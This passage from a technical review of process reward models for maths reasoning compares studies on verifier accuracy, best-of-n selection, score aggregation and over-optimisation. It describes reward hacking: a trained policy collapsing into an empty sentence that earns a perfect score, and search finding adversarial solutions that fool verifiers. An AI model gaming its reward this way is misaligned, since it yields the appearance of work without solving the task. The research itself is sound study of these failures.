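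The experiment is also limited by its small policy, which could solve hardly any AIME problems. The PRMs therefore had almost no correct solutions to reward, and the score could rise only through flawed or empty ones. On problems that a policy can sometimes solve, accuracy might rise along with the score, at least for a while. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, a policy of the same size trained with the same Qwen PRM still solved 31.2% of GSM8K problems, so collapse into one empty sentence isn't inevitable. The experiment also tested only two families of PRM, which is too few to support a claim about PRMs in general.

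*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared different rewards for training a policy with only half a billion parameters. It used GPT-4o to classify the trained models' errors and found that models trained only on step rewards often contradicted themselves. The paper suggests that such rewards encourage text that is plausible line by line but inconsistent as a whole. Models whose reward also depended on the final answer made fewer severe errors.

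Tiwari and colleagues also found that text optimised purely to raise the score can inflate the ratings of flawed solutions, though the two larger PRMs resisted this much better than the smallest.

### Why style matters only some of the time

Rewording hardly changed the scores of ordinary solutions, but it lowered the scores of the trained policy's solutions by 0.169. One possible reason is that the Skywork PRM with 7 billion parameters scored the ordinary solutions, while the version with 1.5 billion scored the trained policy's. The smaller verifier may be more sensitive to style in general.

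However, a single verifier could produce both results. For the larger Skywork PRM, rewording changed the score by −0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so some rewordings raised it slightly. If these changes followed a bell curve, the best of 1,000 independent rewordings would score about 0.14 above the original, even though the average change would still be about −0.02. Reinforcement learning repeatedly reinforces whatever scores higher, so it can find such wordings and then move beyond the range of ordinary text. Rewording the resulting text returns it to an ordinary style and removes the gain.

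Search can have a similar effect without any training. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* describes how larger searches reach unfamiliar partial solutions that PRMs wrongly score highly.

Ordinary text may also be less safe than Tiwari and colleagues' averages suggest. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested more than changes in wording. They added redundant steps, reordered steps where the logic allowed it, and inserted words such as "clearly". They used 4,687 solutions to 1,000 problems and had planted errors in about half of the solutions. Redundant steps raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than a tenth of its value in 47.6% of cases. Reordering lowered the correlation between Math-Shepherd's scores and correct answers from an already low 0.381 to 0.229.

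These effects may be smaller than they look, because a rise from 0.020 to 0.023 counts as inflation just as a rise from 0.80 to 0.92 does. The effect of padding also depends on how step scores are combined. Shihab and colleagues prove that when a solution's score is the average of its step scores, padding raises it only if the added steps score above that average. Three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.70, and adding three restatements that score 0.9 raises the average to 0.80. The minimum stays at 0.3 unless the padding also changes the scores of the original steps. The study also needs confirmation because it lists a Skywork PRM with eight billion parameters, while other studies of that family test versions with 1.5 and 7 billion.

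### Consistency between the question and the solution

A verifier that checks whether a solution answers the question should be nearly useless without the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing the question in best-of-n selection. The table gives the average accuracy of the selected answers on four sets of mathematics problems. The Qwen policy generated 16 solutions per problem for a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM to score, and the Llama policy generated eight for RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B.

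| What the PRM received | Qwen policy, Skywork PRM | Llama policy, RLHFlow PRM |
|---|---|---|
| No selection by a PRM | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 33.0% |
| Solution without the question | 66.1% | 31.1% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 65.5% | 30.8% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| Solution with a different question | 65.4% | 23.2% |

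The differences for the Qwen policy are small because selection added only about two points to begin with. The results for the Llama policy are clearer. Selection kept 6.3 of its 8.2 points of benefit without the question, but did worse than no selection with the wrong question.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models track consistency more than causality, meaning that their scores depend more on whether the parts of the text are consistent with one another than on whether the solution follows from the problem. But a verifier can do a lot of legitimate checking without the question, because most solutions restate the relevant numbers and every calculation can be checked on its own. Xu and colleagues also measured score changes directly and found that changing the numbers in the question affected the scores more than removing the question did, so the PRM did use the question when it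 was present.

A check for consistency would still miss some errors. If a policy misreads the question and then reasons validly, only a comparison with the question can reveal the mistake. The check would also miss the false cosine identity in the ProcessBench example, because nothing else in the solution contradicts it. Xu and colleagues' experiments don't measure how often this happens, because they record final answers and changes in score, not verdicts on wrong steps.

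### Reasoning traces unlike the training data

PRMs can work on new problems if the solutions resemble those they were trained on. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM on 224 science and mathematics questions from recent exams. Given 100 solutions per question, it picked a correct one more often than an ORM or a majority vote did.

Models that reason at length write a different kind of text, in which they try an approach, express doubt, backtrack and recheck earlier results. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on such text. At every step, the policy wrote five continuations, and the system kept the one with the highest PRM score. The table gives each policy's accuracy without and with this guidance.

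| Policy | Reasons at length | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No | 66% → 68.8% | 30% → 36.4% | 24% → 25.1% |
| Mathstral-7B | No | 40% → 54.6% | 17% → 24.6% | 11% → 16.2% |
| NuminaMath-7B | No | 43% → 52.2% | 19% → 21.6% | 10% → 14.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | No | 36% → 48.0% | 11% → 18.8% | 11% → 19.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 74% → 72.8% | 51% → 48.4% | 34% → 29.8% |
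| GPT-OSS-20B | Yes | 72% → 70.0% | 47% → 46.1% | 15% → 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 54% → 49.4% | 24% → 41.5% | 15% → 14.0% |

Guidance helped the ordinary policies on every benchmark but lowered the reasoning models' accuracy in eight of nine cases, by up to 4.6 points. In the ninth case, the distilled DeepSeek model gained 17.5 points on OlympiadBench, more than any other policy gained on any benchmark. This contradicts the paper's claim that guidance gives reasoning models no benefit.

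Dontsov and colleagues fitted linear formulas that predict the PRM's score from the activity in each of its layers. For ordinary solutions, the early layers predicted almost nothing, and only later layers did better. For reasoning traces, the second layer already explained more than 60% of the variation in scores. Early layers mostly process the surface of a text, so the researchers suspect that the PRM scores these traces largely by their appearance.

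The researchers then broke the activity of a middle layer into 32,768 features and picked out 50 that respond mainly to reasoning traces. Forty of these respond to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and special characters, and ten respond to mathematical content. The researchers selected features that distinguish reasoning traces from ordinary solutions, and formatting is one of the most obvious differences between the two, so this split doesn't measure how much formatting affects the PRM's verdicts. They also didn't test whether switching the features off changed the scores.

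Guidance may also have failed for other reasons. A remark such as "Wait, is that correct?" is hard to score for correctness because it makes no mathematical claim, but it may lead the policy to find an error. A PRM that prefers a confident continuation would then remove a useful check. Some policies also had little to gain. Qwen3-8B solved 74% of MATH-500 problems in one attempt and 75% in at least one of four attempts. The study measured only final answers, so it shows that the PRM chose poorly among continuations but not how many wrong steps it accepted.

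### Is "fluency detector" a fair description?

The Qwen PRM responds to more than fluency, contrary to Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that current PRMs are fluency detectors and not verifiers of reasoning. In their own results, changing the numbers in a question lowered this PRM's score by 0.85, even though the solution was exactly as fluent as before. The same PRM located the first error in 68% of flawed MATH solutions in ProcessBench, most of which presumably read as smoothly as the sound ones.

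The rewording tests also don't measure sensitivity to fluency, because GPT-4o replaced one fluent version with another. A direct test would compare clumsy but correct solutions with polished but wrong ones, and none of the eight changes does this. The description fits the Skywork PRMs better, since the larger one hardly reacted to false assumptions and the smaller one rewarded a style of solution that was almost never correct. But a model that predicts success could also overlook a false assumption for reasons unrelated to fluency.

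Describing these PRMs as consistency checkers fits more of the evidence. They catch many contradictions within a solution or between a solution and its question, but they miss false claims that nothing else in the text contradicts. Their scores are also less reliable on text unlike their training data, including text written by reasoning models and text that a policy learned to produce because it earned reward.

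The empty sentence that earned a perfect score fits neither description. It is fluent, but so were the failed solutions that the policy replaced with it. The Qwen PRM's score was correct as a judgment of the step, because the sentence contains no error. The fault lay in the reward, which the policy could earn by avoiding mistakes without solving the problem.

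## Why can a verifier that misses wrong steps still do well in best-of-n tests?

Researchers often compare PRMs by best-of-n tests, which count a solution as a success if its final answer is right, however many mistakes its steps contain. A verifier can therefore do well in these tests without finding many errors.

### Losing a point for being right

Suppose a weak policy writes four flawed solutions for reducing 16/64 to its lowest terms, and two verifiers score the steps in each. A solution's score is its lowest step score.

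| Solution | Working | Answer | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Crosses out the sixes | 1/4 (right) | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| B | Divides both numbers by 16, but takes 64 ÷ 16 to be 6 | 1/6 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| C | Divides both by 4, but takes 64 ÷ 4 to be 14 | 2/7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| D | Divides both by 8, but takes 64 ÷ 8 to be 9 | 2/9 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the strict verifier correctly rejects all four solutions, while the lenient one accepts A. But best-of-n selection has to choose one. The strict verifier chooses B, whose method is valid apart from one slip, and gets no point. The lenient verifier chooses A and gets the point.

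If the policy had also written a sound solution, the strict verifier would probably have chosen it. The lenient verifier would have succeeded too, whether it chose the sound solution or A. Giving a low score to a right answer with flawed reasoning can therefore lose a point in this test but never gain one. Finding errors helps only when it lowers the scores of solutions with wrong answers.

Zhang and colleagues annotated a random sample of solutions with correct answers from the policy used in their best-of-n tests, and found flawed reasoning in a substantial share.

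Other comparisons that score verifiers against final answers have the same weakness. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) prompted reasoning models to judge solutions either step by step or as a whole. The solutions that the step-by-step judges approved had right answers more often, but these judges also rejected more of the solutions with right answers. Flawed reasoning may have justified some of those rejections, but the comparison counts them all as mistakes.

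### Three PRMs in reverse order

Zhang and colleagues trained one PRM on human labels, one on a model's judgements and one on their own Monte Carlo labels. The PRMs ranked in that order on ProcessBench, from best to worst, and in the reverse order in best-of-eight tests. The table gives the percentage of best-of-eight problems for which each PRM chose a solution with the right answer, with each solution scored by the product of its step scores.

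| Benchmark | Monte Carlo labels | Model-judged labels | Human labels | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.0 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| MATH | 87.6 | 86.8 | 86.9 | 87.1 |
| Minerva Math | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.1 | 41.2 |
| GaoKao 2023 | 71.4 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 43.6 | 43.7 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| College Math | 48.2 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 47.8 |
| MMLU STEM | 71.9 | 71.9 | 70.9 | 73.8 |
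| **Average** | **65.9** | **65.3** | **64.9** | **66.2** |

Zhang and colleagues argue that PRMs which tolerate flawed reasoning get inflated best-of-n scores. The argument is sound, but the gaps between the PRMs' scores are too small to prove it. Minerva Math accounts for more than two thirds of the Monte Carlo PRM's one-point average lead over the PRM trained on human labels. The 4.8-point difference on that benchmark amounts to only 13 of its 272 problems. Without Minerva Math, the average lead shrinks to 0.4 points. On OlympiadBench, the three PRMs rank in the same order as on ProcessBench, though they are only 0.4 points apart.

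These scores can also differ for other reasons. In an earlier trial by the same team, the PRMs with hard and soft Monte Carlo labels, which had tied on ProcessBench, scored 65.5 and 64.4 in best-of-eight tests. That difference is as large as the reversal, and the PRM with soft labels scored below the one with human labels.

All three PRMs also did worse than a majority vote, which takes the most common of the eight answers and needs no verifier, so the table ranks three verifiers that were not worth using in this setting. Many of the problems also can't show which verifier is better, because choosing a different solution would not have changed the result. This applies to the roughly one quarter of problems where none of the eight solutions had the right answer, and to those where all eight did.

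The results do support a more modest conclusion, that two verifiers can differ greatly at finding errors and still get nearly the same best-of-n score. The clearest case is an ORM and a PRM with 72 billion parameters each. The ORM had an average F1 of 38.9 on ProcessBench and the PRM had 78.3, but they scored 68.9 and 69.3 in best-of-eight tests. When a stronger policy wrote the solutions, the ORM scored 70.8 and the PRM 70.7. These tests measure whether the chosen solution's final answer is correct, which is what an ORM is trained to predict.

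Finding errors can still help. The 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues released found far more errors than the other nine small PRMs in their main comparison. It was also the only one of the ten to beat the majority vote, with a score of 67.6. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, also found that models which judged steps more accurately tended to have higher accuracy on whole attempts. In its best-of-eight tests, filtering attempts by outcome and then using the step judgements to select one improved results for every policy. In the 16/64 example, such a selector could keep A if its first stage identified the right answer, and it would prefer a sound solution if there were one.

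### How much of a score comes from flawed solutions?

In ProcessBench, 32% of the solutions that reached the right answer to OlympiadBench problems had an error in their reasoning. If the same share applied to the solutions that the Monte Carlo PRM chose, flawed solutions would account for 14 of its 43.6 points on that benchmark. This estimate is rough, because other models wrote the ProcessBench solutions and experts there also marked missing justifications as errors. But the possible inflation is many times larger than the gaps between the three PRMs' scores, so checking the reasoning could change their order.

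How much lucky answers inflate test scores also depends on how the system selects an answer. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) preferred majority voting to Pass@N, where one right answer is enough, partly because voting is less exposed to lucky answers. About 8% of the right answers on MATH had incomplete or incorrect reasoning, compared with about 30% among samples that lost the vote but were the only right answer out of 256. A lucky answer has to recur to win a vote, but in best-of-n selection it can win after appearing once if the verifier scores it highly.

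### Ranking is a different task from catching errors

Tolerance of flawed reasoning is only part of the explanation. ProcessBench requires a verdict on each step, while best-of-n selection only requires the verifier to rank the solutions well. Suppose a PRM gives 0.74 to wrong steps and 0.95 to correct ones. Its scores are too high for a threshold of 0.5 to reject any wrong step, and ProcessBench penalises that. Best-of-n selection does not, because ranking solutions by their lowest step score still puts every sound solution above every flawed one.

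Researchers can reduce this problem by adjusting the threshold. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* does so for PRMs whose scores are not probabilities, choosing the threshold that gives the highest F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench.

Conversely, a verifier that finds errors well can do poorly in best-of-n tests if its step labels are too coarse to rank solutions. Zhang and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview mark every step 1 or 0 and chose the solution with the largest share of correct steps. Although the model's average F1 on ProcessBench was 71.5, it scored only 65.3 in best-of-eight tests. It scored 67.6 when it instead compared solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament. One likely reason for the lower score is that many solutions tied for first place when ranked by share of correct steps, because the model found no errors in them.

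### When the final step decides

A PRM that scores every step may still choose solutions mainly by their answers. Suppose it scores each solution by its lowest-scoring step. One solution has a wrong step scored 0.70 and a right answer scored 0.95. Another has a wrong step scored 0.75 and a wrong answer scored 0.20. If every other step scores 0.90, the first solution gets 0.70 and the second gets 0.20. The PRM has accepted a wrong step in both, but it picks the first solution because it gave the second one's answer a low score.

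Zhang and colleagues recorded which step received the lowest score in each of the eight solutions per problem. For four open PRMs (EurusPRM-Stage1, EurusPRM-Stage2, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B), it was the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. If the lowest score fell on a random step, the share would be about 13% for solutions of 7.6 steps, the average length in ProcessBench. The share was much lower for the two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released.

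A response's lowest step score decides its rank when step scores are combined by taking the minimum, and strongly influences it when they are multiplied. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these PRMs have shifted from assessing the process to assessing the outcome, and they blame developers for optimising PRMs for best-of-n tests.

The training labels could also explain the drift. A value model should often give its lowest score to the final step of a solution with a wrong answer, because the policy can recover from an earlier mistake but not from a wrong final answer. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B was trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the two EurusPRMs derive their step scores from a model trained on labels for whole solutions. Such PRMs could behave like ORMs even if nobody had tuned them on best-of-n tests. A low final score can also be correct because the final step contains an error, and the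 measurement doesn't separate these cases.

### Which rule suits which labels?

When a PRM is trained on Monte Carlo labels, its early scores predict whether the solution will reach the right answer, and those predictions can turn out wrong as later steps are added. For example, one solution may start with an unusual approach that rarely works for the policy but reach the right answer this time, while another starts conventionally and goes wrong.

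| Solution | Scores after each step | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual approach, right answer | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Usual approach, wrong answer | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

Using the minimum or the product of the step scores ranks the wrong answer higher, because both penalise the first solution for doubts that its later steps have resolved. Using the last score ranks the right answer higher. But when humans or a model judge the steps to produce the labels, a later success doesn't cancel an earlier error, so the low score should still count.

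Zhang and colleagues report that using the last score worked significantly better than the other two rules for several PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, and worse for PRMs trained on human or model-judged labels. Their full results follow this pattern less consistently. The table gives average best-of-eight scores for five PRMs.

| PRM | Labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
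| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo, filtered by a judge | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

The advice holds for the last two PRMs but for only one of the first three. When a 72-billion-parameter policy wrote the solutions, the last score was not the sole best rule for any PRM. Most of its losses came from MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions, where RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B scored 67.1 with the last score and 83.4 with the product. The final step of such a solution may do little more than name an option, leaving the PRM little to judge. On the other six benchmarks, the last score and the product differed by at most 0.6 points on average for the four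 PRMs trained by the *Math-Shepherd* method.

The rule for combining step scores also affects the reversal. Changing from the product to the minimum raised the PRM with human labels from 64.9 to 65.6, closing most of its gap to the Monte Carlo PRM's 65.9. The Monte Carlo PRM might also gain from a different rule, so a fair comparison would use the best rule for each PRM.

Researchers don't consistently match the rule for combining step scores to the training labels. Ding and colleagues used the minimum for their PRM, although it was trained on Monte Carlo labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* tested the same method with the product. Best-of-n scores for the same verifier can therefore differ between papers.

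Some rules for combining step scores do well in best-of-n tests even though they let high scores on other steps outweigh an error the verifier has detected. For judges that reason before scoring, *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* found that averaging the step scores on a log-odds scale gave better results than taking the minimum. Under such an average, a ten-step solution scores 0.91 if nine steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, meaning the judge rated that step almost certainly wrong. A sound solution whose steps all score 0.85 gets only 0.85, so the system chooses the flawed one.

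### Best-of-n and step accuracy over several rounds of training

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SAPO*, tracked both measures while a small policy and its verifier trained each other. (This is a different team from Chen, He and colleagues, who trained one model to give two scores.) In each round, the verifier scored the steps of sampled solutions, and the largest drop between neighbouring scores marked the likely first error. To check whether the error was there, the policy sampled continuations from that step and from the one before it. The corrected labels were used to train the next verifier, and that verifier's scores were used to train the next policy.

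Chen and colleagues had each verifier choose among at least 50 different solutions to each GSM8K problem, generated by a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. After several rounds, best-of-n accuracy had fallen for every verifier tested, while the process reward models (PRMs) had steadily become more accurate at judging steps. An outcome reward model (ORM) had the best best-of-n results at first, but the PRMs later overtook it. Chen and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is not a reliable way to evaluate a PRM.

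GPT-4o labelled the first error in each solution in the step test, and the researchers then removed every solution that had a right answer but a wrong step. The test therefore doesn't measure how the PRMs judged such solutions, and the experiment doesn't show that the PRMs lost points by rejecting them.

The verifiers may also have become worse at selection. The step test used the same solutions throughout, but the policy changed as it trained on the verifier's scores, and it may have learned to write solutions that the verifier overrated. If the best-of-n candidates came from the updated policy, both results could be accurate, because the verifiers could have improved at judging ordinary solutions while getting worse at judging those from a policy trained on their scores.

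### When tolerance does no harm

The lenient verifier in the 16/64 example made the better choice for someone who needs only the answer, such as an engineer who wants a number and will never read or reuse the working. That engineer should prefer a verifier that picks right answers more often. Best-of-n accuracy measures this directly, as long as the test problems resemble those the system will be used on. If shortcuts that worked on the benchmark fail on the new problems, the score will overstate the verifier's accuracy there.

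Tolerating wrong steps does harm when someone relies on those steps. A student may learn an invalid method from a solution with the right answer, and a proof has no separate answer that could make up for a false step. It also does harm when developers train on the chosen solutions. Wang, Yang and colleagues warn that a policy trained on right answers with flawed reasoning may mainly learn the answers rather than how to solve the problems. A reward model that scores such solutions highly won't remove them from the training data.

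In step-by-step search, the effect is less clear. Zhang and colleagues had a policy write eight candidates for each next step and kept the one their PRM scored highest. With the 72-billion-parameter PRM, this averaged 66.6% accuracy, compared with 66.5% when the ORM of the same size chose among eight finished solutions. They point out that a correct step doesn't always lead towards the answer, and suggest that value models may suit search better. If only the final answer matters, scoring a wrong step highly may not hurt the search when the policy can recover from it.

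## What happens to verifier errors as best-of-n draws more samples?

Most of the best-of-n tests described so far drew eight solutions per problem. Drawing more makes it more likely that at least one is sound, but it also gives the verifier more flawed solutions that it might accept. Which effect is larger depends on how the system chooses among the solutions.

### A verifier that only accepts or rejects

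Suppose each solution the policy generates for a problem is correct with probability p. The verifier accepts a wrong solution with probability α, its false acceptance rate, and rejects a correct one with probability β, its false rejection rate. The system draws n solutions and picks one at random from those the verifier accepts. If the verifier rejects them all, the system picks at random from all n.

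A solution is both correct and accepted with probability p(1 − β), and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)α. The verifier therefore accepts a solution with probability

q = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

An accepted solution is correct with probability p(1 − β)/q. This is also the chance that a random pick from the accepted solutions is correct, whether there are two of them or two hundred. Extra samples only make it more likely that the verifier accepts something at all, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. As n grows, this probability approaches 1, and accuracy tends to a ceiling:

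p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α)

For a finite n, we also need the case in which the verifier rejects everything. A rejected solution is correct with probability pβ/(1 − q), so the full formula is

accuracy = [1 − (1 − q)^n] × p(1 − β)/q + (1 − q)^n × pβ/(1 − q)

With n = 1 the formula reduces to p, as it should. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* derives the same formula. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a version without the last term, because there the system gives no answer if the verifier rejects every sample.

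The table gives the accuracy of four verifiers when one solution in five is correct (p = 0.2).

| Samples | α = 0.3, β = 0 | α = 0.05, β = 0 | α = 0.05, β = 0.3 | α = 0, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 41% | 56% | 46% | 49% |
| 8 | 45% | 74% | 63% | 72% |
| 16 | 45% | 82% | 75% | 92% |
| 64 | 45% | 83% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| Ceiling | 45% | 83% | 78% | 100% |

Best-of-n accuracy levels off at 45% after about eight samples if the verifier accepts 30% of wrong solutions. Lowering that rate to 5% raises the maximum accuracy to 83%.

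A test with few samples may not reveal the accuracy ceiling. Iyengar proves that false acceptances lower accuracy by at most nα, where n is the number of samples and α is the verifier's false-acceptance rate. With α = 0.01 and four samples, the loss is at most four percentage points, so the verifier looks almost perfect.

### Do false rejections only slow the climb?

According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, false acceptances limit the accuracy best-of-n can reach, while false rejections only increase the number of samples it needs. The proof of the second claim assumes that α is zero, meaning the verifier never accepts a wrong solution. The system then only has to draw samples until the verifier accepts a correct one, as in the last column of the table.

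The claim fails for any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong solutions. With α = 0.05, raising β from 0 to 0.3 lowers the ceiling from 83% to 78%. The reason is easier to see if we write the ceiling as odds:

odds that an accepted solution is correct = p/(1 − p) × (1 − β)/α

With p = 0.2, the odds that a solution is correct are 1 to 4 before verification. Acceptance by a verifier with α = 0.05 and β = 0 multiplies those odds by 20, to 5 to 1. If the verifier also rejects 30% of correct solutions (β = 0.3), acceptance multiplies them by only 14, to 3.5 to 1. Raising α to 0.071 while keeping β at 0 would have the same effect on the odds.

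Making a verifier stricter therefore raises the ceiling only if it removes a larger fraction of false acceptances than of correct acceptances. If a stricter threshold lowers α from 0.05 to 0.04 but raises β from 0 to 0.3, the ceiling falls from 83% to 81%.

Reducing false acceptances is still the better way to raise the ceiling. Each halving of α doubles the odds, while removing every false rejection from a verifier with β = 0.3 multiplies them by only 1.43. But reducing false rejections can matter more when n is small. In the table, the verifier with 5% false acceptances beats the one with 30% false rejections at four and eight samples, and it stays ahead up to nine.

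The paper's best-of-n experiments sum the scores of all solutions that share an answer, so a single false acceptance can lose to several solutions that agree on another answer. The experiments therefore don't test the theorem directly.

The formula needs error rates for whole solutions, but PRM benchmarks usually give them for steps. Suppose a verifier accepts a solution only if it accepts every step, and its mistakes on different steps are independent. If α and β now denote the step-level rates, a sound solution of T steps passes with probability (1 − β)^T, and a solution with one wrong step passes with probability α(1 − β)^(T−1). The ratio of the first probability to the second is again (1 − β)/α, whatever the length. On PRMBench this ratio is 1.4 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 2.0 for GenPRM-7B, so GenPRM-7B, the stricter verifier, would have the higher ceiling but need many more samples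 to reach it. The ratio is squared for solutions with two wrong steps, so solutions with a single error are the hardest to filter out.

### When problems differ

These calculations use the same p and α for every problem, but both vary. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved MATH problems in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

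Differences in p between problems lower the ceiling. Suppose a policy solves half of the problems in 40% of attempts and never solves the other half. The average p is still 0.2, but with α = 0.05 and β = 0 the ceiling falls from 83% to 47%, because drawing more samples doesn't help on the problems it never solves.

A verifier may also do worse than chance on some problems. If the correct solutions to a problem use an unfamiliar method and the wrong ones look routine, it might accept 60% of the wrong solutions and only 40% of the correct ones. With p = 0.2, drawing more samples then lowers accuracy from 20% to 14%. If the verifier rarely accepts any solution to such problems, this decline starts only after many samples, so average accuracy over all problems can rise at first and fall later.

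The formula also assumes that the samples are independent. This is reasonable when the policy writes each solution from scratch, as long as p and α are the rates for that specific problem. If the policy keeps repeating one wrong answer that fools the verifier, the samples are still independent, but α is very high for that problem.

Asking more judges about the same solution often repeats the same mistake. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems passed at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Suppose a judge accepts correct solutions 80% of the time. Of the wrong solutions, 30% pass 60% of the time, and the rest never pass. With p = 0.2, one verdict per solution gives a ceiling of 53%. A majority vote over very many verdicts accepts every correct solution and every wrong one that passes 60% of the time, so the ceiling falls to 45%.

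Voting lowers the ceiling if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### A ceiling for answers and a ceiling for reasoning

The formula works for any definition of "correct", but p, α and β all change with the definition. Suppose 20% of a policy's solutions have the right answer and 32% of those contain flawed reasoning, the rate in the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench. Then 13.6% of all solutions are sound. A verifier that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones has a ceiling of 83% if "correct" means a right answer, but 57% if it means sound reasoning.

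Drawing more samples does not close the gap between automatic and manual accuracy, because the accepted solutions always contain sound and lucky ones in the same proportion. This may be why Wang, Yang and colleagues found that the gap remained as they drew more samples. To narrow it, a verifier has to reject lucky solutions more often than sound ones.

### When the highest score wins

A PRM gives graded scores, and best-of-n usually keeps the highest-scoring solution rather than a random one above a threshold. Selection therefore gets stricter as n grows. With 1,000 samples, the chosen solution is typically in about the top thousandth of the policy's solutions by PRM score.

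Accuracy can fall instead of levelling off as best-of-n draws more samples. This can happen when a verifier's scores are informative except at the very top, where a few flawed solutions have some feature that the verifier greatly overrates.

| Score | Share of all solutions | Correct within this group |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 60% | 5% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 9% | 80% |
| Above 0.99 | 1% | 20% |

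The next table compares two ways of using these scores, assuming that differences within a group carry no information.

| Samples | Random choice among scores above 0.9 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 34% | 42% |
| 16 | 63% | 62% |
| 64 | 74% | 51% |
| 256 | 74% | 25% |
| 1,024 | 74% | 20% |

With four samples, choosing the highest-scoring solution works better than choosing at random among the accepted ones. With 64 or more, the samples often include a solution from the overrated top group, and the highest-score rule always selects it. Random choice avoids the decline in accuracy because the top group makes up only a tenth of accepted solutions. Iyengar proves that, as the number of samples grows, accuracy under the highest-score rule approaches the share of top-scoring solutions that are correct. This share can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted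 solutions.

Researchers call such a decline over-optimisation, meaning that the winning score keeps rising while true quality falls. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) observed an early case in mathematics in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They introduced GSM8K and trained an outcome verifier to choose among solutions to its problems. With a six-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose up to 400 samples per problem and then began to fall. They suggested that a larger search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier", and they used 100 samples in most of their tests.

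### The first scaling law

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) turned this kind of observation into a formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring the true quality of a huge number of responses would have taken too many human ratings, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences. They then used best-of-n to pick the response that a smaller model scored highest, and measured that response's quality with the large model. The responses followed general written instructions and were not mathematical solutions.

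The formula uses a distance, d, between the selected responses and the policy's ordinary ones. For best-of-n, d is the square root of log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in true quality is

R = d(A − Bd)

where A and B are constants fitted to each reward model. (The paper calls them α and β, but they are not error rates.) The gain peaks at d = A/2B and disappears at d = A/B. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. Their dependence on the amount of training data was less regular, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the study gives no explicit law for it.

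Under this law, best-of-n over-optimises slowly. The distance grows only from 1.9 at n = 100 to 2.4 at n = 1,000 and 3.2 at n = 60,000. If true quality peaked at 100 samples, 92% of the gain would remain at 1,000, and the gain would not disappear until about five million. The made-up verifier above loses its advantage much sooner because its bad group is confined to the top 1% of scores. Real PRMs may behave like either, and we can't infer which from the law's success on general instructions.

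Gao and colleagues also showed that independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the decline in true quality they observed. If a score is true quality plus such noise, choosing the highest score selects partly for high noise. True quality then rises less than the score suggests, but it keeps rising as n grows. The errors must therefore have had some other structure.

### Which errors make accuracy fall?

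Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out which structures have this effect. Let u be the fraction of the policy's solutions that score below a given one, and let Q(u) be the chance that a solution at that rank is correct. The highest-ranked of n solutions has rank u with probability density n × u^(n−1), so the accuracy of best-of-n is

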